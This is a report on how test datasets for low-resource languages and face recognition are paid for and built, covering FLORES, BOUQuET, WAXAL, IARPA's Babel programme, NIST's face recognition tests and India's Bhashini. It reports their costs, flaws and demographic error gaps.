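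Newer grants continue to add languages. Meta supported the group behind NaijaVoices to make datasets in 11 more, including Igala and Urhobo in Nigeria and Serer in Senegal. In January 2026 the Masakhane Hub, which belongs to the network that took over part of the Lacuna Fund, asked for proposals for datasets in 50 African languages (Onyeagoro, 2026, *Masakhane Hub Launches RFP to Build AI Datasets for 50 African Languages*). The LINGUA Africa programme also made awards in 2026, but they are too recent to compare fairly with the earlier grants on cost or use. The Gates Foundation joined a broader language coalition the same year.

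The University of Pretoria and Masakhane now both manage this funding and use it to make data. That keeps decisions close to people who know the languages. It also means that more funded projects may compete for the same few specialists, the shortage Marivate described, and that panels may struggle to find reviewers with no stake in the proposals.

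## FLORES, a translation test that Meta paid for and gave away

A company may pay for a test set because it needs one itself, then publish it. The best-known example for low-resource languages is FLORES, which Meta, then called Facebook, built to measure machine translation. It contains about 3,000 sentences, each translated by humans into every language it covers. FLORES began in 2019 with two language pairs, Nepali–English and Sinhala–English, and grew to 101 languages in 2021 and 204 in 2022, according to *Expanding FLORES+ Benchmark for more Low-Resource Settings* (2024). A volunteer group now maintains it as FLORES+.

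### How Meta built it

*The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (Goyal, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest documentation of the 101-language version. Ten people in Meta's laboratory picked short runs of consecutive sentences from the English editions of three sister sites of Wikipedia: Wikinews, Wikijunior (children's books) and Wikivoyage (a travel guide). They started from English because many smaller Wikipedias have few well-written articles. The same sentences appear in every language, so a developer can test translation between any two languages, such as Spanish and Aymara, a language of the Andes.

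To run the test, a developer has a system translate the sentences and compares the output with the human translation, called the reference. A program scores the output out of 100 based on how many short sequences of words the two share. Meta's version of this measure, spBLEU, splits text into word fragments the same way for every language, because some languages, such as Burmese, do not put spaces between words.

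Meta hired two translation agencies, chosen after a trial on 100 sentences, and a separate agency to check their work. The translators were supposed to work without translation software, but many submissions closely resembled the output of public translation engines. A program compared each translation with the engines' output. If more than 10% of a language's sentences looked copied, the agency had to translate them again.

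Reviewers then checked a 20% sample, or about 600 sentences per language. They marked mistakes such as mistranslation, bad spelling and unnatural phrasing, weighted them by severity and scored each language out of 100, with 90 as the pass mark. Agencies had to redo work in 45 languages, some of them three times. The average language took two months. About half of the accepted languages scored above 95. Several languages never reached 90, so Meta left them out. A threshold like this probably excludes the languages with the fewest professional translators, which also need tests most.

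Meta published 997 of the sentences for adjusting systems and 1,012 for testing them during development. It kept the other 992 on its own server as a held-out test.

### Why Meta paid

Alhanai and colleagues paid roughly $1 to $2 an item for their eight African languages. At those prices, 3,001 sentences in 100 languages besides English would cost about $300,000 to $600,000, and 200 languages would cost twice as much. These estimates exclude the cost of Meta's own staff and the repeated work.

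Meta needed the test for its own translation models. Goyal and colleagues immediately used it on a Meta model extended to 124 languages, and found that translation into and out of most African languages struggled to reach 5 points out of 100 when neither side was English. Meta used the larger version the same way in *No Language Left Behind* (2022), its project to translate 200 languages with one model. Because Meta was building models for all these languages at once, the test was probably worth more to Meta alone than it cost, even if other companies used it without paying.

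Once Meta had the translations, publishing them cost little. In return, other researchers reported scores that Meta could compare with its own, and some corrected the test or added languages to it. People also use FLORES for purposes Meta had not built it for. It is now one of the two most widely used tests of whether software can identify the language of a text, according to *OpenLID-v3* (2026).

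### What native speakers found

In *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024) had volunteer students and researchers in computing and linguistics check the public sentences in their own languages.

| Language | Changed in first part (997 sentences) | Changed in second part (1,012 sentences) | Share of checked sentences changed |
|---|---|---|---|
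| Hausa | 632 | 70 | 35% |
| isiZulu | 190 | 226 | 21% |
| Xitsonga | no figure | 83 | 8% |
| Northern Sotho | 67 | 62 | 6% |

The Hausa text had the worst errors. Its translators had turned Planned Parenthood, an American health organisation, into a phrase meaning "planned parents", and often left out special letters of the Hausa alphabet. Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected that much of the text was machine-translated, because several wrong word choices matched Google Translate's. This is unconfirmed, since exact matches were few and Google's system may have changed since 2021. Meta's check for copied text was meant to catch such cases. The volunteers changed 63% of the first Hausa part and only 7% of the second. Different translators may have worked on the two parts, or the volunteers may have checked the second less thoroughly, in which case it still contains many errors.

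Abdulmumin and colleagues did not rescore any translation system on the corrected text, so the effect on published results is unknown. They scored the old version of each changed sentence against the new one and got 57 to 76 out of 100, depending on the language and part of the dataset, where identical text would score 100. Errors that large could matter in Hausa, where a third of the sentences changed, but would matter much less in Northern Sotho.

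Two later corrections to FLORES moved scores in opposite directions, according to *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task* (Dale, Burchell and colleagues, 2025). Revisers changed two-thirds of the Norwegian Bokmål sentences, removing English turns of phrase, and translation systems scored lower on the new version. Revisers also corrected 36% of the sentences in Standard Moroccan Tamazight, a Berber language, and systems scored higher.

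### A re-evaluation in four languages

In August 2025, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues challenged Meta's pass mark in *Languages Still Left Behind*. They recruited one native speaker each of Asante Twi, Japanese, Jinghpaw (spoken mainly in northern Myanmar) and South Azerbaijani. Each speaker judged the first 50 sentences of the first public part, using Meta's error categories. Goyal and colleagues had not explained how they turned errors into a score, so Taguchi's team made two formulas. One gives a sentence three points if correct, two for a minor error, one for a major error and none for a critical error. The other subtracts penalties for errors in proportion to the number of words.

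| Language | Correct sentences out of 50 | Sentences with critical errors | Score by sentence | Score by word count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76 | 83 |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70 | 94 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64 | 86 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40 | 71 |

Jinghpaw scores far below 90 on both formulas, and it is hard to explain only one correct sentence in 50 by a strict marker alone. In one original sentence, police asked protesters to move back onto the pavement because traffic was building up, but the Jinghpaw version told people to organise the houses that blocked the way. The case against Asante Twi is much weaker, since it passes on the second formula. Many of the South Azerbaijani errors concern an invisible character that separates letters, and spelling varies among people who write the language. Each language had only one judge, so nobody can tell how much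 of the result reflects personal taste. The 50 sentences came from the start of the file, so they probably cover only about 14 articles.

Taguchi and colleagues also objected to the English sentences. Some contained terms the judges did not know or could not translate naturally, such as "pit stop" in motor racing. Jinghpaw has no native word for spring, because its speakers live where there are not four seasons. Goyal and colleagues' own count of topics supports the objection. Of the 3,001 sentences, 1,529 are about travel and 67 are about health, and farming is not among the ten topics. A system could therefore score well on FLORES and still mistranslate a farmer's question about a sick cow.

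An experiment with Jinghpaw shows how this choice can mislead a developer. Taguchi's team took a small version of Meta's 200-language model and trained it further on Jinghpaw folk tales and histories. For translation into English, its score rose from 2.3 to 12.6 on other stories from the same collection and from 17.4 to 22.4 on textbook dialogues from elsewhere, but fell from 12.8 to 5.9 on FLORES+. A developer who relied on FLORES+ would have rejected the better model for stories and conversation.

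Their other experiment is less convincing. To show that FLORES+ rewards copying, they made fake translations using only names copied from the English. They added fifty dummy words to each because the scoring formula penalises very short output. Even so, the average score was 0.29, apparently out of 100, which is far below what real systems score.

### One label for two ways of writing

A translation can be correct in one variety of a language and still be wrong for many of the language's speakers. FLORES+ has one Tsonga text, in the South African form. In Mozambique, about 1.8 million people speak a closely related variety, Xichangana, which borrows from Portuguese and spells many words differently. For *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation in Multilingual MT Evaluation* (2026), Ali, Mateus and Mangue had linguists translate the public sentences into Xichangana, then scored the same Google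 Translate output against both texts. It scored 22.4 against the South African text and 7.1 against the Mozambican one. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, scored 21.4 when asked for South African Tsonga and 7.5 when asked for Xichangana.

Spelling explains part of the gap. The Mozambican text uses "sv" 3,681 times where the South African text almost always has "sw", and the scoring program treats the two as different. Ali and colleagues did not ask speakers whether they could understand Google's output, so the 15-point drop measures how far the output differs from the Mozambican written form, not how much meaning was lost. Still, a developer who looked only at the Tsonga score would have had no reason to suspect a problem in Mozambique.

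### Who pays for the repairs

Meta gave FLORES away without a lasting budget for corrections, and the people who corrected it found time or money elsewhere. Volunteers corrected the four African languages. Research agencies in the United States and Japan supported Taguchi's team. The Lacuna Fund and Google.org paid for the Mozambican translations, so some of the grant money described in the last section now fills gaps in a company's test. *Correcting the Tamazight Portions of FLORES+ and OLDI Seed Datasets* (Öktem, Farhi and colleagues, 2025) describes joint work by a Barcelona cooperative called Col·lectivaT, a community group and freelance translators. The city of Barcelona and the Catalan government funded the cooperative's other collections, according to Col·lectivaT's *Tamazight language data*, and may have supported this work too.

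The Open Language Data Initiative (OLDI) coordinates the corrections and publishes FLORES+. Of its nine listed organisers, two work for Meta, one for Google, one for Apple, one for the Common Crawl Foundation, which archives the web, and four for universities. One of the nine is Abdulmumin, who led the 2024 correction. The companies therefore probably still contribute staff time, though others do most of the translation.

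OLDI collects new material through a yearly call at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The 2024 call brought ten submissions covering 16 languages (Burchell, Maillard and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT 2024 Shared Task*), and the 2025 call brought eight. WMT (2026) announced another round with an August deadline. Contributors to FLORES+ may not use or even consult machine translations unless the organisers agree to an exception in advance.

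FLORES has grown much more slowly since Meta stopped paying. Meta added about 100 languages in roughly a year. FLORES+ had gained only about twenty language varieties since 2022 by February 2026, when it had 225, according to *OpenLID-v3*. The new translations also vary in completeness. For Southern Uzbek, which is written in Arabic script in Afghanistan, a single linguist translated only the first public part. Correcting the translations doesn't keep them out of training data, and *CommonLID* (2026) warns that FLORES+ often ends up there, so scores on it are likely too high.

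### Testing 1,600 languages

Meta itself paid for a replacement. In *BOUQuET*, Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues (2025) criticised existing tests, including FLORES, for their focus on English, narrow range of styles and exposure to contamination. For BOUQuET, linguists wrote new sentences in seven languages, including French, Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish, then translated them into English. A Guarani speaker in Paraguay can therefore translate from Spanish instead of English. The 1,750 sentences include dialogue, social media posts and instructions, and are easier to translate than those in an earlier Meta test. Meta initially kept 522 of them hidden and invited volunteers to translate the public ones into any written language.

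By 2026 BOUQuET covered 275 languages, according to *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), Meta's paper on translation for 1,600 languages. Mozilla's Common Voice project contributed 16 and the open call two. Meta commissioned the rest from agencies. Agencies that worked only from English delivered worse translations, raised costs and left much of the work undone. Translators were easier to find when they could work from French, Indonesian, Swahili or Spanish. FLORES used English as the source for every language, which may explain some of its errors.

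Even with this money, most of the 1,600 languages have no test of ordinary writing. Alastruey and colleagues used three tests, counting dialects and scripts separately:

| Test | Language varieties | Kinds of text |
|---|---|---|
| Gospel of John | 1,561 | 1 |
| BOUQuET | 275 | 8 |
| FLORES+ | 213 | 3 |
| At least one of the three | 1,714 | |

The paper does not give the number of varieties that appear only in the Bible test, but its separate counts for languages with more data and languages with less put the number between 1,312, if BOUQuET and FLORES+ overlap as little as possible, and 1,426, if they overlap as much as possible. Between 77% and 83% of the varieties therefore have only Bible text to test on.

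Meta chose the Gospel of John because translators have put the Gospels into more languages than other books of the Bible, and John differs most from the other three. About 30% of its verses still closely resemble verses elsewhere in the Bible. Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge that models have probably read the whole Bible in training, but present the test as the best available signal for these languages. *CommonLID* reports that developers often have only religious text for both training and testing a language, and that the resulting systems work well only on religious text. For most of the 1,600 languages, Meta's evidence that its model can translate them comes from scripture, and it is unknown how well the model would translate a clinic's instructions.

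### Google's gift of speech

Google has also given away speech data. Its WAXAL collection took three years to build and holds more than 11,000 hours of recordings in 21 African languages, about 1,250 of them transcribed, according to Google's *Introducing WAXAL*. Makerere University in Uganda, the University of Ghana and the Rwandan organisation Digital Umuganda led most of the collection. Speakers described pictures in their own languages, so their words were not translated from English as the FLORES sentences were. Google released the recordings under an open licence. The partners kept ownership of what they collected, so they can build on it without asking Google, though they would need their own money to do so.

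WAXAL is mainly data for building speech systems. It averages about 60 transcribed hours per language, much less than the 500 in African Next Voices but enough to set aside ten for a test. However, a test made of picture descriptions would leave out much of what people want to do with a phone, such as ask for a price or explain where it hurts.

### A developer that sets its own exam

Meta chose the languages and topics in FLORES, designed the scoring measure and then reported its own model's scores. It could gain an advantage from this without cheating. Goyal and colleagues added training data for the test languages that their existing model did not cover, which made the model more useful but also prepared it for the test. Other developers had to catch up on languages that Meta had chosen for its own plans. In 2026, Alastruey and colleagues used outside measures of translation quality alongside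 BLASER 3, which Meta built.

The Jinghpaw results suggest that a company's test can overstate how well its models translate. A larger version of Meta's 200-language model scored 14.0 on FLORES+ for translation into English but 2.3 on the stories. Meta's models may do well on FLORES+ partly because their training text resembles it. Any system trained mostly on formal web text would have the same advantage, so this is weak evidence that Meta favoured itself.

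Because Meta released the sentences, outsiders can check them and run competitors' systems on them. Taguchi's team could not have found the Jinghpaw errors otherwise. When Ali and colleagues tested translation from Portuguese, Google Translate outscored a Meta model by 22.4 to 18.9 in South African Tsonga and by 18.2 to 14.7 in Chichewa, the main language of Malawi. The Meta model was a small version of the company's 2022 system, so the comparison does not show which company now translates better.

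## Tests run by the US government: Babel languages and face recognition

Meta built FLORES to test its own models, and the US government has also paid for test data to meet its own needs. Its intelligence analysts want to search phone calls in languages that earn software companies little, and its border officers compare the faces of travellers from every continent. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, ran the Babel speech programme from about 2012 to 2016. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, ran Babel's open tests and still tests face recognition software.

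### Telephone speech in 25 languages

Babel was meant to help analysts find particular words in huge amounts of recorded speech. IARPA's *Babel Kickoff Summary* describes a situation in which few analysts understand the language of a recording, no speech technology exists for it, and the agencies need a quick way to pick out the recordings worth an analyst's time. About 330 of the world's more than 7,000 languages have over a million speakers, but researchers had studied only a few of them. Many of their speakers have low purchasing power, which did not matter to an intelligence agency.

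IARPA's Babel programme aimed to build a transcription system for any new language within a week, good enough for keyword search, according to its web page, *Babel*. IARPA called for proposals in April 2011, and the four lead contractors were Carnegie Mellon University, IBM, Raytheon BBN and a computer science institute at Berkeley. *The Babel Program and Low Resource Speech Technology* explains that IARPA wanted languages that differed in their sounds, tones and grammar, because the methods had to work on any language. The main concern was not how many people spoke a language or what they might want from a speech system.

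By the last test, in 2016, the teams had packs of speech in 24 languages and were tested on a new one, the 25th. Mary Harper, the IARPA official behind the programme, counted 26 in the title of a talk, *Learning from 26 Languages* (Harper, 2014). The data company Appen made the packs from telephone calls, some scripted and some free conversation, recorded in the speakers' own countries.

| Language | Hours of speech | Recorded | Publicly catalogued |
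|---|---|---|---|
| Cantonese | about 215 | 2011 | 2016 |
| Assamese | about 205 | 2012–2013 | 2016 |
| Igbo | about 207 | 2014–2015 | 2019 |
| Javanese | about 204 | 2014–2015 | 2020 |

These figures come from catalogue entries for Cantonese (Andrus, 2016), Assamese (Linguistic Data Consortium, 2016), Igbo (Adams, 2019) and Javanese (ISLRN, 2020). If the other packs were about as large, 25 packs would hold roughly 5,200 hours. IARPA's programme page gives no budget. At the $244 to $333 an hour that the later African speech projects cost, 5,200 hours would cost $1.3 million to $1.7 million, not counting the cost of the four research teams.

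Each pack came with transcripts. For Bengali, Appen supplied them in both Bengali script and Roman letters, so that researchers who could not read the script could use them. The packs also recorded each speaker's demographics, according to NIST's *Appendix J* (2015). These details matter because results could differ greatly between dialects of one language, as Brno University of Technology (2013) found while working on the programme.

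### The surprise language

Each year the teams spent about nine months developing methods on known languages, were tested on those, and then had a few weeks to build a system for a language that IARPA had kept secret. In the first round they practised on Cantonese, Pashto, Tagalog and Turkish, and the secret language was Vietnamese.

NIST opened the surprise test to outside teams under the name OpenKWS, for "open keyword search". NIST ran the 2014 round to this timetable:

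1. From 24 March, teams downloaded a locked pack of speech and transcripts for building a system.
2. On 2 April, NIST sent everyone the password at the same time.
3. From 14 April, teams downloaded a second locked pack, containing the test recordings.
4. On 23 April, NIST sent that password and the list of keywords.
5. By 30 April, teams returned the places where their systems had found the keywords. NIST reported the results a week later.

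The teams therefore had three weeks to build a system and one week to search with it, which was still easier than IARPA's goal of one week. Teams got less help in later rounds. The 2016 surprise pack had 80 hours of training audio, only half of it transcribed, and no pronunciation dictionary, according to NIST's *OpenKWS16 Evaluation*.

NIST scored the searches with a measure called term-weighted value. A perfect search scores 1, and missed keywords lower the score more than false alarms do. This suits the job because an analyst can dismiss a false alarm after a few seconds of listening but may never hear a call that the search missed. The measure also penalizes dropped words more than inserted ones, so the Brno team warned against choosing systems by the usual count of transcription errors.

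A surprise language works as a held-out test only once, because the teams have the recordings after the round and IARPA needs another language for the next year. That made Babel an expensive way to keep a test secret, though the used languages became training data for later rounds. The results show only how quickly a skilled team can build a search tool from a small amount of speech. An Igbo speaker can't use them to find out which commercial product understands Igbo best.

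### After IARPA moved on

The Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which distributes language data to researchers, now supplies the packs. When it released the Assamese and Bengali packs in 2016, subscribing members received them automatically, standard members could include them in their 16 free collections, and non-members could pay for a research licence. Member companies sign a different agreement from non-profit members. The consortium's terms keep the recordings off the open web, so a developer is less likely to train on them by accident. They also require a fee and paperwork from a student in Lagos who wants to test a speech recogniser in Igbo.

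NIST reused Babel's Pashto recordings in its 2017 pilot speech test (NIST, 2018). Babel's methods were probably used more widely than its recordings. *Resources and Benchmarks for Keyword Search in Spoken Audio* (Nadimpalli, 2022), a paper on Indian languages, credits Babel with a major role in speech research on low-resource languages and notes that most of the techniques went into Kaldi, a free toolkit for building speech recognisers. This is good evidence that researchers used what Babel taught them, but weak evidence that anyone still tests systems on the language packs.

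In January 2017, IARPA called for proposals for its next language programme, MATERIAL. The new task was to retrieve relevant speech and text in another language in response to a question typed in English. IARPA again paid for an open test that NIST ran, and 37 teams competed, according to Slator's *Found in Swahili*. One MATERIAL team worked on nine languages, including Pashto and Tagalog from the Babel list but not Assamese, Igbo or Javanese.

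After IARPA moved on from a language, the recordings remained but the yearly test stopped. The Babel recordings were released several years after they were made and are now more than a decade old, so they lack newer words and the sound of newer phones. IARPA had no reason to pay for new ones once it had its answer about methods. Igbo is better off than many of these languages because the Nigerian speech project NaijaVoices has since collected new recordings, paid for by donors who wanted Igbo speakers to have working tools.

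### Running the software on secret photographs

NIST's face recognition tests have lasted longer, partly because government agencies keep using the technology and taking photographs. They cover two tasks. In one-to-one verification, software compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person, as at a passport gate. In one-to-many identification, it searches a database for a person, as when police look for a suspect. In both tasks, the software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold.

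NIST runs the software on its own computers, so developers never receive the photographs. Taking part is free and open to any organisation worldwide, according to NIST's *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API*. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, which covers a related test on video, requires developers to sign an agreement, fit their software to an interface that NIST publishes, run a checking program, encrypt the package and send a download link. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) does not allow anonymous entry to the one-to-many test, and NIST publishes the results under the developers' names.

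*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) sets out the other rules, which protect the photographs. NIST supplies no training images, and the software may not learn from the test photographs or contact a server. If it tries to connect to one, NIST stops all of the developer's tests and deletes its reports. A developer may submit new software only once every four months. Published scores reveal a little about the test each time, so a developer who could submit daily could gradually tune a system to photographs they had never seen.

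Developers accept these terms because a good rank helps them sell. ROC (2025), an American vendor, advertises that it ranked first among Western vendors and third in the world at matching border photographs. By March 2026, developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to the one-to-one test, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Developers pay to prepare their software, and the government pays for the computers, staff and photographs.

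The secrecy also disadvantages developers. At a NIST conference in 2025, ROC complained that the tests were becoming saturated, with the best systems scoring near the maximum, and that nobody outside NIST could tell which errors remained. Some of those errors may come from photographs too poor for any software to match. ROC suggested that NIST publish a written analysis of the failures, so that developers could learn from them without seeing the whole test.

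### The 2019 study of who gets mistaken for whom

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, December 2019), the best-known result of this testing, compared the accuracy of 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers across sexes, ages, races and countries of birth. It used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from four government collections: police mugshots, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers entering the United States.

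Face recognition software can link photographs of two different people (a false match) or fail to link two photographs of the same person (a missed match). The rate of missed matches usually varied between groups by a factor of less than three. The rate of false matches often varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100, even in good photographs.

- On the immigration photographs, false matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among people from Eastern Europe.
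- On the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates, and African Americans and Asians also had raised rates.
- Women had two to five times as many false matches as men with most algorithms, and children and old people had more than the middle-aged.

The gap was large even for one of the more accurate algorithms, from Imperial College London. NIST set the algorithm's threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 random pairs of mugshots would match falsely. At that threshold, the false match rate for two people of the same sex was about 1 in 22,000 if both were born in Poland and about 1 in 420 if both were born in Vietnam. If an airport used this software with one threshold for everybody, someone carrying a stolen passport from a person of the same sex and birthplace would therefore be about fifty times as likely to be accepted if both were born in Vietnam as if both were born in Poland.

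Many earlier studies adjusted the threshold separately for each group until the false match rates were equal, then compared missed matches. Real systems use one threshold for everyone, so this method hid the largest difference between groups, which is in false match rates. Earlier tests also paired people at random, so an old man might serve as the impostor for a young woman. Grother and colleagues paired people of the same sex, age and country, since a sensible thief would impersonate someone similar, and the false match rate rose more than tenfold within each country.

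The study did not establish why the gaps exist, but several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that developers' training photographs matter. Some one-to-many systems, including one from the French company Idemia, had no detectable gap in false matches, so differences between faces do not make a large gap inevitable.

### What has changed since

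NIST had been giving developers of one-to-one systems figures by group since 2017, hoping that they would fix the problem. Grother and colleagues, who conceded that developers mainly wanted to reduce missed matches overall, planned reports that would push for equal false match rates. NIST now publishes figures by group for each algorithm. Its *FRTE Demographics* explains that for one-to-one systems, NIST compares the best and worst rates across 50 groups (five regions, five age bands and two sexes). ROC's advertisement gives missed-match rates at a fixed overall false match rate, so a buyer would learn nothing from those figures about differences between groups.

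NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test of one-to-many searches with 654,431 people in the search photographs and 349,746 in the database. In the examples NIST picks out, one false alarm rate for East Asian women is about 200 times the rate for European women, and one for West African women is about 19 times that rate. Another algorithm's rate for every group is within three times its rate for East European women.

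Those ratios partly reflect the size of each group in the database, which holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. A woman in a larger group has more people she could be mistaken for. If false alarms rise in proportion to group size, the East Asian gap shrinks from 200 times to about 60, and the West African gap grows from 19 times to about 50. This correction is rough, because some people have more photographs than others and some algorithms adjust for the size of the database. But it suggests that the uncorrected figure of 19 understates how badly the software tells West African women apart.

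False alarms can do serious harm in a shop or a police station. NIST cites the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system produced thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission. In December 2023 the commission barred the company from using such systems for five years.

Differences between demographic groups persisted in the one-to-one results of September 2026, as Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*. In October, NIST began to require new entrants to reach a minimum one-to-one accuracy before it would run their software on the one-to-many test, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*. The rule should save NIST some computing time on weak software.

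Only NIST holds the photographs, so anyone who wants to test software on them depends on its computers. In 2025 it paused its face and iris tests for a system upgrade, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. During the pause, no outsider could run software on NIST's photographs. Developers could still test on public collections of faces, but those can also be used for training.

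### People who never volunteered

Government files provide test data that no vendor would pay to collect. A company that sells face-recognition door locks in Germany has no commercial reason to photograph thousands of Liberians, but the US government already holds their visa photographs. The files also contain pictures of the same person taken years apart, which testing for missed matches requires because faces age.

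The people in the photographs were applying for visas, travelling, or under arrest. Their pictures were not taken to test software, and travellers who refused to be photographed would usually have had to give up the trip. Some of these people may later be identified by the software that their pictures helped to test. A more accurate system is less likely to lead to false accusations against them, but it is also better at finding them.

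NIST could probably learn a good deal about false matches from volunteers, because a tester can compare every person with every other. Five hundred men and five hundred women from one country make about 249,500 same-sex pairs. These would yield about 11 false matches at the Polish rate above and about 600 at the Vietnamese rate, enough to reveal a fifty-fold gap. Twenty-four countries would need 24,000 volunteers, far fewer than 8.49 million people. The estimates would be less exact, particularly for separate age groups, and NIST would have to pay for recruiting, which it avoids by using existing files. Missed matches would be harder to measure, because volunteers would have to come back years later or bring old photographs.

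NIST's *CHEXIA-FACE 2016 Concept and API* describes a face recognition test that NIST ran in 2016 only on images of child sexual exploitation. The lack of consent is hardest to defend in this test, because the children could not have agreed to the use of their images. But software that recognises them could help investigators find them. The children are often lying down, or their faces are turned or partly covered, so tests on passport photographs would be a poor guide to how well the software works on these images. Possessing such images is illegal in most countries, so developers cannot build the test themselves. Only a government body, or somebody working under its authority, can hold the images and run the developers' software on them.

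The state also decides which people the test covers. For its one-to-many comparison, NIST chose countries with little recent migration between continents and many photographs on file, then grouped them into Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia and East Asia. It used country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity because the files contain nothing more specific. The published groups do not distinguish people by income or by whether they live in a village or a city, and someone who has never applied to enter the United States is unlikely to be in the travel files at all. None of the eight groups represents American Indians, who had the most false matches in the 2019 mugshot tests, because the comparison covers only people born in those four regions.

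## India's public language programme

India's government pays for language data mainly so that its citizens can use public services in the languages they speak, whereas the US government paid for speech data so that its analysts could search foreign telephone calls. India's programme, Bhashini, is formally called the National Language Translation Mission and belongs to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched it in July 2022. It supplies government websites and apps with machine translation, speech recognition and synthetic speech.

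The Eighth Schedule to the Indian constitution names 22 languages, known as the scheduled languages, and the 2011 census counted another 99 outside it, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence for Culture and Languages* (2026). The Digital India BHASHINI Division (2024), which runs the programme, says it aims to provide free data and models for the 22. Speakers of a scheduled language therefore have a claim on the programme regardless of their income, and a stronger one than speakers of other languages.

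### The budget and the universities

Bhashini received 4.96 billion rupees for three years, about $66 million at 2021 exchange rates, according to Swarajya's *How India is using AI to build the internet for local languages*. The figure is plausible, since The Hindu reported that the ministry had earlier proposed 4.5 billion rupees. In 2025 the ministry told parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that Bhashini was one of more than 100 projects in a general research scheme for electronics and computing. The committee's budget tables give totals for the scheme but not for Bhashini.

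Funding for the scheme has been unsteady. In 2022–23, the year Bhashini launched, the scheme spent 2.75 billion rupees of the 5.98 billion first budgeted. Two years later it spent 11.8 billion, slightly more than first budgeted for that year. For 2026–27 the ministry asked for 20 billion and got 12.5 billion, according to the Standing Committee's report of March 2026. The scheme's approval ran to the end of that month, and its renewal was still under review. The ministry expected the new allocation to last two or three quarters of the financial year, until September or December 2026, and planned to ask for more if necessary.

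Much of the work goes to universities. The mission divided this work into 13 projects and gave each to a consortium with one leader, according to IIIT Hyderabad, a technical university whose researchers work on Indian languages. More than 70 research groups at over 30 institutions took part. No single institution had all the computer scientists, linguists and Sanskrit grammarians needed. The university considers the consortia vital to Bhashini's success, but reports that the government's digital accounting systems later hampered them.

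### Plenty of data, few published scores

Under its original roadmap, the mission was to produce benchmark datasets, training data and a system for running the benchmarks, according to Press Information Bureau's *BHASHINI* (2022). By December 2024, the Digital India BHASHINI Division listed eight kinds of data, none of which was a test set. They included 246 million pairs of translated sentences, 12,974 hours of labelled speech and 13,171 hours of unlabelled speech.

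*AI Language Assamese and Other Languages* (2026), a written answer to parliament from India's Ministry of Education, gives the same totals as fourteen months earlier, 246 million sentence pairs and 3.7 million entries of single-language text. Either the text collection had stopped growing or the ministry reused old figures. The answer also counts more than 350 models but gives no accuracy score for any of them, so members of parliament cannot learn from it how often the state's translator gets Assamese wrong.

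The cost of tests can hardly be the obstacle. At African Next Voices' cost of $244 an hour, ten hours of test speech in each of the 22 languages would come to about $54,000. Tripling that to allow for extra checking would still use only about a quarter of 1% of Bhashini's reported budget.

Anyone can get the data from Bhashini's site or from AIKosh, the government's site for AI datasets. Some of it comes from volunteers, who type out recordings, read sentences aloud, translate text and label pictures through a scheme called Bhasha Daan. By August 2022, the typing campaign had reached 31.3% of its target and the recording campaign 17.1%. A newer platform, Bhashini Samudaye, has signed up over 10,000 contributors to create and label data, according to Construction World's *Bhashini Samudaye Onboards Over 10,000 Contributors*.

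Many public services use Bhashini. The portal that village councils use to manage their affairs is available in 22 languages, and farmers can ask a chatbot about a payment scheme. The Press Information Bureau reports that Bhashini offers voice services in 22 languages and text services in 36, and that its models have been used more than four billion times.

It is harder to tell how many people the translation has helped. The division's slides list 110 million farmers assisted and 200 million rail passengers served, but these look like the total numbers of people who use the services, in any language. Narrower counts show only about 4,200 translated complaints on the national grievance portal and 600,000 downloads of the Bhashini app. An evaluation of the ministry's wider online services, summarised in the Standing Committee's 2026 report, found that rural users had not benefited equally,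 partly because of poor connections and gaps in local languages.

### A university laboratory and its test in 22 languages

The best-known Indian test sets of this period came from AI4Bharat, a laboratory at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, in Chennai. Bhashini paid for part of the laboratory's work. Its main private donors were Rohini Nilekani and Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, who gave a reported 360 million rupees (about $4.5 million) in 2022. That is about 7% of Bhashini's reported budget, a large sum for a single laboratory.

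*IndicTrans2* (2023) describes the laboratory's translation model and a new test for it, IN22, which covers all 22 scheduled languages. Meta's FLORES test covered 19 Indian languages at the time. IN22 has three parts, drawn from Wikipedia, other websites and everyday conversation. People translated the sentences from articles about India, according to *A Review of the Marathi Natural Language Processing* (2024). Using articles about India avoids one weakness of FLORES, whose translators had to find words for things such as motor-racing pit stops. As in FLORES, every sentence appears in every language, so translation can be tested in 462 directions.

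At the $1 to $2 an item that Alhanai and colleagues paid for African languages, each thousand sentences of such a test would cost $22,000 to $44,000 across 22 languages. The training data for the same Indian project contained 230 million sentence pairs, of which human translators produced only 644,000. Bhashini lists a similar total, 246 million, so most of the state's published sentence pairs may come from this one laboratory.

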